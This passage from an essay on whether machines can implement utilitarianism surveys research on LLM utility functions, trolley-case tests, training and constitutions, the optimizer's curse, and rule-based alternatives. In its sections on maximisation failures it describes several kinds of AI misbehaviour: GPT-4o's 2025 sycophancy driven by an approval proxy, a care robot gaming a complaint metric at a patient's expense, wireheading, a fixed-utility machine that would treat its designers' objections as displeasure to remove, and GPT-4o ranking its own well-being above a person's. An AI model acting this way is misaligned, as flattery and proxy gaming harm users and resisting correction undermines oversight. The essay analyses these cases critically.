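The technique can also fit numbers to a model's own choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and usually repeated each question ten times.

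They then gave each outcome a bell curve of utility, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. When curves fitted to some choices also predict the others well, a single ranking describes the model's preferences.

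The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) occurred less than 1% of the time, and the utility of a gamble was close to the expected utility of its outcomes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

None of this makes the models utilitarian, because a miser's preferences can be just as orderly. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4o were far from impartial. They fitted the curve

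U(N) = a × log N + b

to the utility of N lives of a given kind, and calculated how many lives of one kind were worth as much as one of another. GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christians for one atheist. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

Even without the national bias, the logarithm conflicts with utilitarianism. A coin toss that saves either 1,000 people or one saves 500.5 on average, so a utilitarian who counts lives would choose it over saving 100 people for certain. On the logarithmic curve with a = 1 and b = 0, however, the certain option scores higher, at 4.6 compared with about 3.5 for the coin toss.

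The curve can also turn a slight bias into a large exchange rate. If two nationalities have the same a but their values of b differ by d, the exchange rate is e^(d/a). A rate of ten to one requires a difference of 2.3 units of utility when a = 1, but only 0.46 when a = 0.2. With the lower a, the model's choices barely respond to how many people are at stake, so even a small preference for one nationality outweighs a large difference in numbers. This is a serious failing in a system meant to count lives, but it is not the same as valuing Americans at a tenth of their worth.

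### Choices that models would rather not make

The main criticism of these results is that the questions forced the models to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same countries on a four-point scale with no neutral point, and obtained a ranking of nationalities. When the scale included a neutral fifth point, GPT-4o consistently chose it and so valued all the lives equally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models the answers "equal preference" and "depends". When asked to state their preferences, the models gave such answers to between 48% and 100% of the questions.

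Mazeika and colleagues partly anticipated this. They noticed that a model with no preference often picks "A" every time, whichever outcome is listed first. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, which correctly records indifference. The fitted utilities predicted choices better after averaging. But averaging doesn't help if a model breaks ties by some feature of the outcomes, such as the name of the country.

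Tie-breaking can't fully explain the result, however. If GPT-4o weighted all lives equally and used nationality only to break ties, it would choose two Americans over one Japanese person, and the exchange rate would be close to one to one. More likely, GPT-4o has a real but perhaps small bias and responds only weakly to the number of lives at stake. The bias doesn't show when a neutral answer is available.

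Which measurement matters depends on the machine's job. A chatbot can and should decline to rank nationalities, but a rescue robot with one oxygen mask and two casualties has to choose who gets it, although it could toss a coin if it had no better way to decide.

It is also uncertain whether these rankings guide behaviour outside the questionnaire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, but its subtitle reports "A Utility-Behavior Gap". A model may rank outcomes consistently without working harder to bring about the ones it ranks highly.

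Engineers can change the rankings by further training. Mazeika and colleagues had one language model play the members of a citizens' assembly, based on US census profiles, and six members voted on each question. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce the vote shares, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. A utilitarian could use the same method but would need different targets, because votes record how many people prefer an outcome but not how much each stands to gain or lose. A model trained on votes could choose the council plan that slightly benefits three neighbours and badly harms two.

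### Half a utilitarian

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale is a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure utilitarian attitudes in people. Five of its nine statements concern impartial beneficence, which means promoting everyone's good equally, even when this requires self-sacrifice. The other four concern instrumental harm, which means harming some people to achieve a greater good. One of the beneficence statements is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could do a great deal of good elsewhere. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and a thorough utilitarian should score high on both sets.

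Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the questionnaire to 15 language models from 2023 and 2024. They used six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and asked everything ten times. Five of the 30 resulting scores were too erratic to use. These are some of the others:

| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
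| Members of the public | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and strongly reject instrumental harm, a combination that matches neither the public nor any major moral theory. The finding on harm is well supported, since ten of the 11 models with usable scores accepted harm less than the public did. The finding on beneficence applies mainly to small models. GPT-4 scored level with the public, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored lower. To check that the result didn't depend on the nine statements used, the researchers had GPT-4 draft many more, kept 90 after review by three experts, and got similar scores from nine of the models.

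The trolley cases show the same reluctance to cause harm. A program that adds up lives should treat pulling the lever and pushing the man off the bridge the same way. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put both cases to four models, 100 times for each wording. The original wording named the dilemma and asked "Should I pull the lever?" or its equivalent. Another described the whole situation. The table gives the percentage of answers in favour of sacrificing the one person.

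| Model | Lever, original | Lever, described | Bridge, original | Bridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 5 | 43 |

GPT-4o scored only 14% on the original lever question, mainly because 69% of its answers were refusals or evasions. None were when the question described the case. Nine days earlier, the same version of the model had said yes to the original question 30% of the time. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, which work through a problem before answering, also usually refused when the question named the bridge case without describing it.

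A "yes" in these tests doesn't always indicate utilitarian reasoning. When Himmelreich asked GPT-4o-mini whether pushing the man was "morally permissible", it said yes 92% of the time. In the lever case, it said "yes" even when the prompt swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". Himmelreich adds that among people, answers that look utilitarian can accompany selfish or antisocial attitudes, which are the opposite of impartial concern.

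### Stating the principle in a prompt

The simplest way to give a language model a utilitarian rule is to state it in the prompt. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested ten prompts with different moral outlooks on trolley-type dilemmas. With a one-sentence utilitarian slogan, models agreed to intervene 82% of the time on average. With prompts about family or the law, the rate was below 45%. The models' explanations contradicted their answers in fewer than 6% of utilitarian cases, compared with 14% when the prompt gave a list of duties. But a longer prompt about virtue produced a rate of 80%, so the 82% figure alone can't show that the models were adding up welfare.

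A model that receives only the slogan must supply all five inputs itself. When asked what to do about possible smoke in Ana and Ben's flat, it can suggest checking the kitchen, estimate the chance of a fire, consider the risk to the neighbours and judge how bad an injury would be. No program described earlier could do this in a situation its designers had not foreseen, so language models come much closer to passing the input test. But the inputs may change with the wording of the question. If one version leads the model to treat injuries as a tenth as bad as another version does, it will let the residents sleep in one case and wake them in the other. It may never write down the numbers that made the difference, which would leave Ben unable to dispute them.

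Some answers avoid the calculation. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B about a library manager who could spread resources evenly across small branches or concentrate them on busy ones. The prompts used the language of utility and efficiency, yet one reply described the choice as a moral dilemma. To decide, a utilitarian would need to know how many people use each branch and how much they would benefit.

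### Training a model to reason as a utilitarian

An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, tried to train a model to apply the principle without being reminded of it. They took 680 dilemmas on which people disagree and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide each one as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 119 dilemmas where the three approaches did not all agree. For the utilitarian version, the model earned 3 points for choosing the utilitarian option and lost 1 for choosing the other. It could also earn up to 2 points for using words from a list of utilitarian vocabulary.

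After training, the model's utilitarian score on 50 new dilemmas rose from 0.207 to 0.964, with prompts that mentioned no moral theory. The same method raised the score for duties from 0.207 to 0.657. It did not raise the score for virtue, which the model's answers already favoured before training.

An and Du calculate each theory's score from s, the share of decisions that agree with that theory. They divide e^(s/τ) by the sum of the same expression for all three theories, so a score of 0.964 doesn't mean that 96.4% of the decisions were utilitarian. If a model agrees with the utilitarian labels 90% of the time and with each of the others 50% of the time, its utilitarian score is 0.96 when τ is 0.1 but 0.43 when τ is 1. The result still shows a large shift towards the utilitarian labels, and that shift carried over to dilemmas outside the training set.

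The labels may not have been correct. In one dilemma, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who can't fight now but will soon be able to. The utilitarian label is to kill him. A careful utilitarian would count the enemy's own life and ask what would happen to prisoners on both sides if soldiers killed the wounded. She would also look for a third option, such as taking him prisoner, which the dilemma doesn't offer. Qwen3-4B learned to imitate what Claude Sonnet 4 produces when asked to sound utilitarian, and nobody measured or added up welfare at any stage.

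De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained Google's Gemma-4 4B by rewarding good arguments instead of approved answers. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had the model argue each one from five standpoints, including utilitarianism. The model wrote eight arguments each time, compared them in pairs and was trained on its own judgments.

Training made the model more consistent: on ambiguous dilemmas, swapping the order of the options changed its answer 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. Its judgement didn't similarly improve. It sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0% against 45.3%) and accepted misleading descriptions of a situation slightly more often. Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Its arguments sounded more certain, with more "must" and "should" and fewer "because"s,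 and this change of style was much the same whichever theory it was defending. Consistent answers to reordered questions are therefore necessary for a utilitarian machine but are weak evidence of good judgement, since the same answer can be wrong each time.

### Writing a constitution

A constitution, in this context, is a document of principles that developers use to train a model. In Anthropic's original method, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer in light of the document and writes a better one, and the developers train on the improved answers. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in 2026, in which it asks Claude to treat moral questions as open and to remain uncertain between ethical views instead of adopting a fixed framework. A developer who wanted a utilitarian model could use the same method with a different document.

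Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, wrote four constitutions, based on consequences, duties, virtues and obedience to humans. The first draws on Bentham and Mill and says that right actions bring about the best outcomes, but it doesn't specify what makes an outcome good or who counts. For each constitution, they trained a version of Mistral-7B on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 revised answers to harmful requests, such as a question about the best time of day to rob a shop.

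They also trained narrower versions whose harmful requests all concerned a single topic, either harassment or illegal acts, to test whether the principles would carry over to new situations. They largely did. The starting model gave unsafe answers more than 90% of the time, and even the least safe narrow version cut that rate by about 56 percentage points. With training on harassment alone, the consequentialist version was the safest of the four overall. But on misinformation, which the researchers had kept out of its training, the narrow consequentialist version did worse than the versions based on duties and virtues.

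Any decent moral theory opposes robbing shops, so the safety scores can't show that a model had become a consequentialist. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore asked each version whether it would say things like "I believe in always following a precise set of rules", even when breaking them would cause less harm. They used 360 such statements. Training on the consequentialist constitution made the model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with duty-based ones, and training on the duty-based constitution had the opposite effect. The narrow versions shifted too, though the training examples included no questions about which theory the models accepted.

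This is good evidence that a written principle can change more than the answers it was used to revise. It is much weaker evidence about the conduct test, because agreeing with utilitarian statements is easier than acting on them, and turning down a would-be robber doesn't require adding up welfare. Del Pinal and colleagues say that if a public body acquires an agent advertised as utilitarian, the agent should be reliably utilitarian in many kinds of situation. Testing that would require giving the agent decisions like the council's vacant plot, where the answer depends on the amounts of welfare, and checking whether it still chose the option with the largest total when the question was reworded.

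## What happens when a machine maximises the result

A machine that always chooses the option with the largest total welfare can still do something terrible. Its forecasts or welfare numbers may be wrong, so it may choose an option that doesn't produce the most welfare. Or its numbers may be right, and people may still think the act that produces the most welfare is morally wrong. Better measurement would reduce the errors but wouldn't resolve the moral objection.

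### Why the best-looking option disappoints

A machine that picks the highest of several estimates will tend to pick one that is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. Suppose a care robot can spend the afternoon in ten ways that would all do the same amount of good. Its estimate for each has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Each estimate is right on average, but the robot acts on the highest of the ten, which is on average 1.54 units too high.

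The overestimate grows as the robot considers more options. Smith and Winkler give the figures for up to ten options, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives them for 100 and 1,000, and DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) calculated the figure for a million in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*.

| Equally good options | Average overestimate of the one that looks best |
|---|---|
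| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | about 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the effect doesn't depend on bell curves or on equally good options. The option that looks best has at least as high an estimate as the option that really is best, and at most as high a true value. The robot's error, meaning its estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large for the option that looks best. Its error about the truly best option averages zero, because all its estimates are right on average, so its error about the option that looks best must average zero or more.

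If all the options are equally good, the curse does no harm beyond making the robot overestimate the result. It does real damage when the robot could have done nothing. Suppose every way of interfering in Vera's afternoon would make her 1 unit worse off, and leaving her alone is worth 0. With one idea for interfering, the robot wrongly thinks it would help about 16% of the time. With ten ideas, at least one looks helpful 82% of the time. With 1,000, at least one practically always does, and the robot overestimates the best-looking one by about 3.2 units, giving it a score of −1 + 3.2 = 2.2. The robot therefore interferes and does harm every afternoon. Anderson and colleagues counted machines' ability to consider every possible action as an advantage, but here the robot does more harm when it considers more actions.

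More computing power doesn't necessarily help, because a machine can use it to examine more options as well as to improve its estimates. If it halves its errors but goes from 10 options to 1,000, the average overestimate rises from 1.5 to 1.6. Extreme errors may also be more common than a bell curve predicts. If one estimate in a thousand contains a gross error, such as a misplaced decimal point that makes an act look far better than it is, a machine has a 1% chance of meeting one among 10 options and a 63% chance among 1,000. If it meets one, it will choose that act.

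The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper gives figures for three options, with the same errors as before. If the true values are 1 unit apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the robot finds the best option 73% of the time. If they are 3 units apart, the overestimate falls to 0.07 and the success rate rises to 98%. The curse is therefore a small problem for a robot choosing between waking two people and leaving them in a burning flat, but a much larger one for a planner comparing thousands of similar health policies.

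### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence of an option's value and combine it with what one expected beforehand. This lowers high estimates, especially the unreliable ones. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a second paper with a similar analysis, published a year after Smith and Winkler's.

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which someone offers you one of ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine are labelled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, but whoever wrote those labels added the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die to the true number. A maximiser takes the box marked 60, which contains 45 coins, as do the other eight inaccurately labelled boxes.

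One can tell that this is a bad choice without opening a box. The dice alone would give the nine labels a variance (a measure of spread) of 66.5, and their actual variance is 71.5, so only about 7% of the spread seems to come from real differences between the boxes. The labels average 48.6, and 60 is 11.4 above that. Adding 7% of this difference to the average gives a corrected estimate of 49.4 for the box marked 60, so the box marked 50 is better.

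The correction changed the robot's choice because one label was more reliable than the others. If all the labels had been equally unreliable, the correction would have lowered the robot's expectations without changing which box it chose. The correction also requires knowing how large the errors are, and Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get these probabilities. We know how dice behave, but a robot in a situation its designers did not foresee would have to guess how wrong its own welfare estimates usually are.

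The method can also miss errors that the estimates share. Smith and Winkler point out that shared errors reduce the curse, since an error that raises every score equally doesn't favour any option. But if the robot overrates every way of interfering by 5 units, comparing those options with one another won't reveal the error, and interfering will still look better than it should relative to leaving Vera alone.

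### Errors that the machine's own acts create

The errors described so far existed before the robot chose, but its choices can also create errors. Suppose it measures Vera's distress by how much she complains, and it has ten hours to spend. An hour of company improves her welfare by 1 unit, and she complains less, so the recorded figure also improves by 1 unit. An hour spent convincing her that complaining is useless improves the recorded figure by 3 units but makes her 1 unit worse off. A robot that maximises the recorded figure therefore spends all ten hours convincing her, and it records a gain of 30 units while her welfare falls by 10.

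In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) mention the extreme case of wireheading, in which a reinforcement learner takes control of its own reward signal. They are more concerned with a machine whose utility function values states of the world. Such a machine would gain nothing by silencing Vera, because silence doesn't change how she feels. But its designers would have to define the valuable states exactly, and Muehlhauser and Helm think a powerful machine would turn any flaw in the definition into a disaster.

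Suppose the designers define pleasure by its mechanism in the human brain, where "hedonic hotspots" add a pleasant gloss to sensations. The machine might use drugs or surgery to add the maximum gloss to every sensation. Or it might rebuild our brains so that we got the most pleasure from something easy to provide, such as lying motionless on the ground. If the definition covered any mind that feels pleasure, the machine might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating one intensely pleasant experience. If it covered anything that works as a reward signal, the tiny minds would only need to raise a number to its maximum.

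According to Muehlhauser and Helm, a machine that maximised satisfied desires would also have reason to change what people want. A person's preferences are often inconsistent, so no possible world satisfies them all. They also conflict with other people's preferences, as when two people want the same house. Making everyone want only to lie on the ground would solve both problems, and it would probably take fewer resources than building a utopia.

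These outcomes are extreme because a utilitarian total has no upper limit and variety does not in itself add to it. Suppose a given amount of energy can produce 5 units of pleasure in ordinary human lives or 5.01 units in digital loops. A machine maximising the total would use all the energy for loops, even though they produce only 0.2% more pleasure.

Muehlhauser and Helm state two assumptions about the machine. It has "superpower", so it can reshape the world in ways that nobody expected, and "literalness", so it follows its exact specification without the common sense that people would use to interpret it. They imagine a genie that will enforce one moral theory throughout the universe for ever, and therefore also assume that nobody can correct it later.

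Without those powers, a care robot told to maximise Vera's pleasure might still give her too much morphine, but it couldn't rebuild her brain, and a nurse could switch it off. It is also less plausible that a language model would take the instruction literally than it was for the programs of 2012. A current model asked to make people happy will know that this doesn't mean surgery. But that knowledge wouldn't restrain a machine with a fixed utility function. The machine would count its designers' horror only as some displeasure, which it could outweigh or remove.

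Some of these cases may also not be mistakes. If the tiny minds feel nothing and only push up a number, the machine is maximising the wrong thing. But if they feel intense pleasure, and pleasure is all that makes a life go well, its result is right even though we dislike it. Muehlhauser and Helm take our dislike as evidence that pleasure isn't the only thing we value. A hedonist could reply that we are bad at imagining the pleasure of a trillion minds.

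Muehlhauser and Helm's argument isn't specifically against utilitarianism. They expect a superpowerful machine to find ways around rules too, and machines that learn from examples to draw the wrong lessons. They even recommend a theory of satisfied desires, provided it counts informed desires, much as Harsanyi proposed.

### Approval in place of benefit

A much smaller failure of this kind happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT began to praise almost any idea, however impractical or harmful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

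OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

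A small change in the weights given to quality and approval can lead a system to favour flattery. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If quality counts double, the frank answer wins 21 to 19. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins 14 to 13, and training then makes flattery more likely in every similar conversation.

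OpenAI's tests did not prevent the release. Its automatic evaluations looked good, though none of them measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the good results. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The trial couldn't have shown whether the model was too flattering, because it measured whether users were pleased, and training had gone wrong by relying on the same measure.

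OpenAI concluded that the release had been "the wrong call". It said it would test for flattery before future releases and block a release over bad behaviour even when the measurements looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people come to regret. But long-term satisfaction is still a proxy, and a heavy drinker could be satisfied for years with an adviser who never mentions the drinking.

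GPT-4o was not instructed to add up welfare, and a thumbs-up records only the user's reaction, not the effect on the colleague he has just decided to shout at. The case also doesn't establish how much harm the new signal did by itself, since OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It does show that a proxy can work well until someone trains a machine to increase it. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the errors did not cancel out between users as random ones might have, because they all tended towards flattery.

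### One life for five

Anderson and colleagues set four tests for a moral theory that tells people how to act. The theory must be consistent, meaning it never calls the same act in the same circumstances both right and wrong, and practical, meaning people can follow it. It must also be complete and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists.

Jeremy's developers think the version of utilitarianism behind the program is consistent and complete and "can be made practical", so the only remaining test is whether it agrees with intuition. Their example of killing one unimportant person to save five important ones violates the intuition that it's wrong to kill one person to save several.

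Utilitarianism gives everyone's welfare the same weight, so the one person can be "unimportant" only in having less welfare to lose or in mattering less to the welfare of others. But the example works without either difference. If each death removes 100 units of welfare, killing one person to save five loses 100 units and prevents a loss of 500.

A machine could recommend killing one person to save five without having a bug. If the programmer raised the harm assigned to being killed from 100 to 600, and each other death still counted as 100, the machine would no longer make that recommendation. But it would still kill one to save seven, because seven deaths would count as 700. The 600 would also no longer measure welfare, because the victim loses no more by being killed than each of the others would lose by dying. The programmer would have added a moral rule against killing and hidden it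 in the data. Anderson and colleagues instead replaced the single principle with several duties.

### What utilitarians can say

Mill replies in the last chapter of *Utilitarianism* that justice is part of utility. People need security more than almost anything else, he argues, so society does best when it protects everyone's rights. Anderson and colleagues call this a "heroic attempt" that has not convinced most ethicists.

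A related reply is that real killings have side effects. *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'* (Grau, 2010) describes a doctor who kills a healthy but lonely person and uses the organs to save five patients, for a net gain of four lives. But suppose there is a 10% chance that someone finds out, and that 100 people would then die because fear kept them away from hospital. The expected loss is 10 lives, so the doctor should not do it. The same calculation favours the killing if the chance of discovery is below 4%, and critics can describe a case where nobody would find out.

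Side effects can protect patients better when a machine decides, because if 10,000 hospital robots ran a program that sometimes killed patients, somebody would certainly find out. The designer could hardly justify the program by the chance that one killing stays secret. But the protection is weaker if a robot estimates the side effects afresh for each patient, because it is then open to the optimiser's curse. Suppose every such killing would really lose 6 more lives than it saved, and the robot's estimates have a standard deviation of 2. With 1,000 patients to consider, the killing that looks best will score on average about −6 + 3.2 × 2 = +0.4, so the robot will often kill someone even though every killing does more harm than good.

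Utilitarians can also deny that our intuitions are good evidence. Muehlhauser and Helm, who aren't arguing for utilitarianism here, review experiments in which the smell of fresh bread, a faint bad smell or feeling clean affected people's moral judgements. Like Shulman and colleagues, they think the principles people cite are often rationalisations. If so, when utilitarianism clashes with our intuitions, the fault might be in us rather than the theory.

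Psychologists have since had trouble repeating some findings of this kind. Even if the findings are right, a smell that makes people judge a little more harshly can't explain why nearly everyone condemns the organ-stealing doctor. The argument also weakens the case for utilitarianism, because its supporters rely on intuitions too, such as the thought that suffering is bad whoever suffers. A utilitarian needs a reason to trust these intuitions and distrust the one about the doctor. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves rely on our dislike of the digital loops to show that pleasure isn't everything.

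### Whether the objections apply to robots

Philosophers made most of their objections to utilitarianism with human agents in mind. Grau uses the 2004 film *I, Robot* to ask which of them still hold when the agent is a robot. In the film, a central computer called VIKI predicts that humanity will destroy itself and takes control by force to prevent this. Nothing in the film suggests that VIKI has calculated wrongly, but the audience is still meant to want it to lose.

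A well-known objection to utilitarianism is that it asks people to give up a part of themselves. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If he saves his wife only after checking that an impartial theory allows it, he has had "one thought too many". Human lives depend on such attachments and projects, and utilitarianism requires people to be ready to drop them whenever doing so would produce a better total outcome.

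Grau thinks this objection has much less force against a robot. A robot has no wife, and its designers largely decide whether it has projects of its own, so they could build one that has nothing to give up. Grau adds that it might be wrong to build a robot with a humanlike self and then require it to sacrifice its projects to an impartial calculation.

The film's hero, Del Spooner, hates robots because one of them saved him from drowning instead of a young girl. He had a 45% chance of survival and she had 11%. Grau considers whether the robot was just a poor utilitarian, since the girl had more life ahead of her. Del's chance of survival was about 4.1 times hers, so saving her would have had the higher expected value only if she had more than about 4.1 times as much at stake. If she had 70 years left and he had 40, the expected gain was 7.7 years from trying to save her and 18 from trying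 to save him. Grau thinks that Del really objects to the robot making such a calculation at all. That seems a weak complaint against a rescue robot, which had no attachment to either of them and had to choose somehow.

Rawls raised a different objection, that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. It makes sense for Ana to accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. When a doctor kills one patient to save five, the patient who dies gets none of the benefit. Grau points out that this is equally true if the doctor is a robot. He concludes that we shouldn't build robots that treat people as utilitarians would, even if we could.

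A utilitarian will answer that the five patients are separate persons too, and that each of them will die if the doctor does nothing. This is a fair reply to the charge that the theory overlooks individuals. It doesn't answer people who think that killing is worse than failing to save, and redesigning the robot won't settle that disagreement.

Grau sees one possible use for utilitarian robots. If robots could feel but had no strong sense of themselves as individuals, it might be acceptable to sacrifice one for the good of the others, and they should apply utilitarian principles to one another. That would avoid Rawls's objection, but it would require measuring the welfare of robots, which is even harder than measuring Vera's.

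### Mistakes and unwelcome answers

The optimiser's curse, the silenced complaints and the flattering chatbot count against utilitarianism's implementability, because they show that a machine can have the right formula and still fail the conduct test by the theory's own standard. They don't show that utilitarianism is false, since a company that maximises profit can suffer from the same curse, and a utilitarian would agree that the robot should have left Vera alone. The problems are most serious for a machine that searches widely, acts on rough estimates and has nobody to correct it. A machine with a few well-understood options may do very well.

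If a machine with accurate numbers kills one person to save five, it has implemented utilitarianism perfectly. Anyone who objects to the killing is objecting to the theory, or at least to letting a machine act on it. Grau's objection to utilitarian robots is of this kind, as is that of Anderson and colleagues.

When a machine recommends something dreadful, it may be hard to tell whether the recommendation is correct but unwelcome or simply a mistake. Suppose killing someone really would be best in 1 case in 10,000, and the machine always recognises such a case, but it also mistakenly recommends killing in 1 of every 100 other cases. In a million cases, it will correctly recommend about 100 killings and mistakenly recommend about 10,000, so about 99% of its recommendations to kill will be mistakes. Even a utilitarian who gives moral intuitions no weight should therefore want the machine to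 ask before it kills anyone.

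## Using the principle indirectly or in part

Utilitarianism may be the right standard for judging a machine's acts without being the right program for it to run. A utilitarian can therefore approve of a machine that follows a rule, such as always asking before it kills anyone, regardless of what it calculates. Designers can also use the principle in part, for instance by letting the machine maximise welfare only among acts that pass other moral tests.

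### A standard and a method

Critics have often objected that nobody could apply act utilitarianism to real situations. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such objections confuse a criterion of rightness, which is an account of what makes acts right, with a decision procedure, which is a method for making decisions. In golf, for instance, the player who takes the fewest strokes wins, but a player who thinks about the score in the middle of a swing will probably play worse.

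Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes a "sophisticated consequentialist" as someone committed to acting for the best but willing to use whatever way of deciding achieves that. In some emergencies, people who stop to compare outcomes will act too late, so they do better to train themselves to react quickly. Other choices, such as which shoelace to tie first, aren't worth any thought. Deliberation also leads to a regress, because someone who wants to deliberate for the best length of time must first decide how long that should be, and before that how long to spend deciding it. Railton thinks people escape this through habits of giving more time to some kinds of decision than others. A faster computer would only go through the regress more quickly, so it also needs a rule that sets a fixed limit, such as two seconds for a smoke alarm.

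### Does the advice hold for machines?

Brad Hooker (2020) reports in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that nearly all consequentialists advise people not to make everyday moral decisions by calculating expected value. He gives several reasons, and more computing power would remove only some of them.

An AI system could calculate with almost no delay. Hooker imagines a commuter who can't decide between two cheap bicycles and meanwhile loses 45 minutes every working day by walking. After 60 working days the commuter has lost 45 hours, which matters far more than which bicycle to buy. A program could compare the bicycles in a second and wouldn't make arithmetic mistakes.

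Ignorance is harder to remove. People may not know what their options are, what might follow from each, how good or bad those outcomes would be, or how likely they are. A powerful computer can list more options and often make better forecasts, but it can't work out how bad a broken night is for Ana compared with Ben just by computing faster.

People also tend to underestimate how much an act harms others when it benefits them. A care robot may have no interests of its own to favour, but the company that sells it does, and programmers could bias the robot's calculations towards those interests.

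The last reason is trust, and computing power barely affects it. Hooker argues that if we knew other people would lie, steal or break promises whenever their calculations favoured it, we would spend much of our time protecting ourselves. Suppose 100 residents ask their care robots whether a relative is well, and the true answer is bad news for ten of them. Lying spares those ten at most 5 units of distress each, or 50 in all. But if the residents know that the robots lie in such cases, the other 90 can't rely on good news and lose 1 unit of reassurance each, or 90 in all, so the policy of lying does more harm than good. Each robot could still calculate correctly that its own lie would help, since one more undetected lie does almost no damage to trust.

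A machine has less reason than a person to avoid calculating, but it still has some. Calculation suits a robot deciding which room to clean first, where it has good data and nobody is relying on its word, but works much less well when Vera asks the robot about her sister.

### Rules chosen for their results

In one indirect design, the designers give the machine the moral rules they expect to do the most good when followed. They still need forecasts and welfare numbers, but they can work on these before the machine is in use, when they have time to test the rules on many cases.

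They also need to judge the rules by the total value of the resulting acts, not by how often the rules pick the best act. Hooker compares a decision procedure that leads to 990 best possible acts and 10 disasters with one that leads to 1,000 acts that are all slightly worse than the best. If a best act is worth 10 units, a slightly worse one 9, and a disaster −1,000, the first procedure totals 9,900 − 10,000 = −100 and the second totals 9,000. A test that counted how often a program chose the best act would give the first procedure 99% and the second 0%.

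The philosopher R. M. Hare's two-level theory combines rules with calculation. When people have enough time and information, they think at the critical level and work out which act has the best consequences. Otherwise, they think at the everyday level and follow the rules they grew up with. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* quotes Gary Varner's comparison of these rules to the instrument landing system that guides pilots who can't see the runway. A two-level machine would have a store of moral rules, a utility calculator, and a condition for switching between them.

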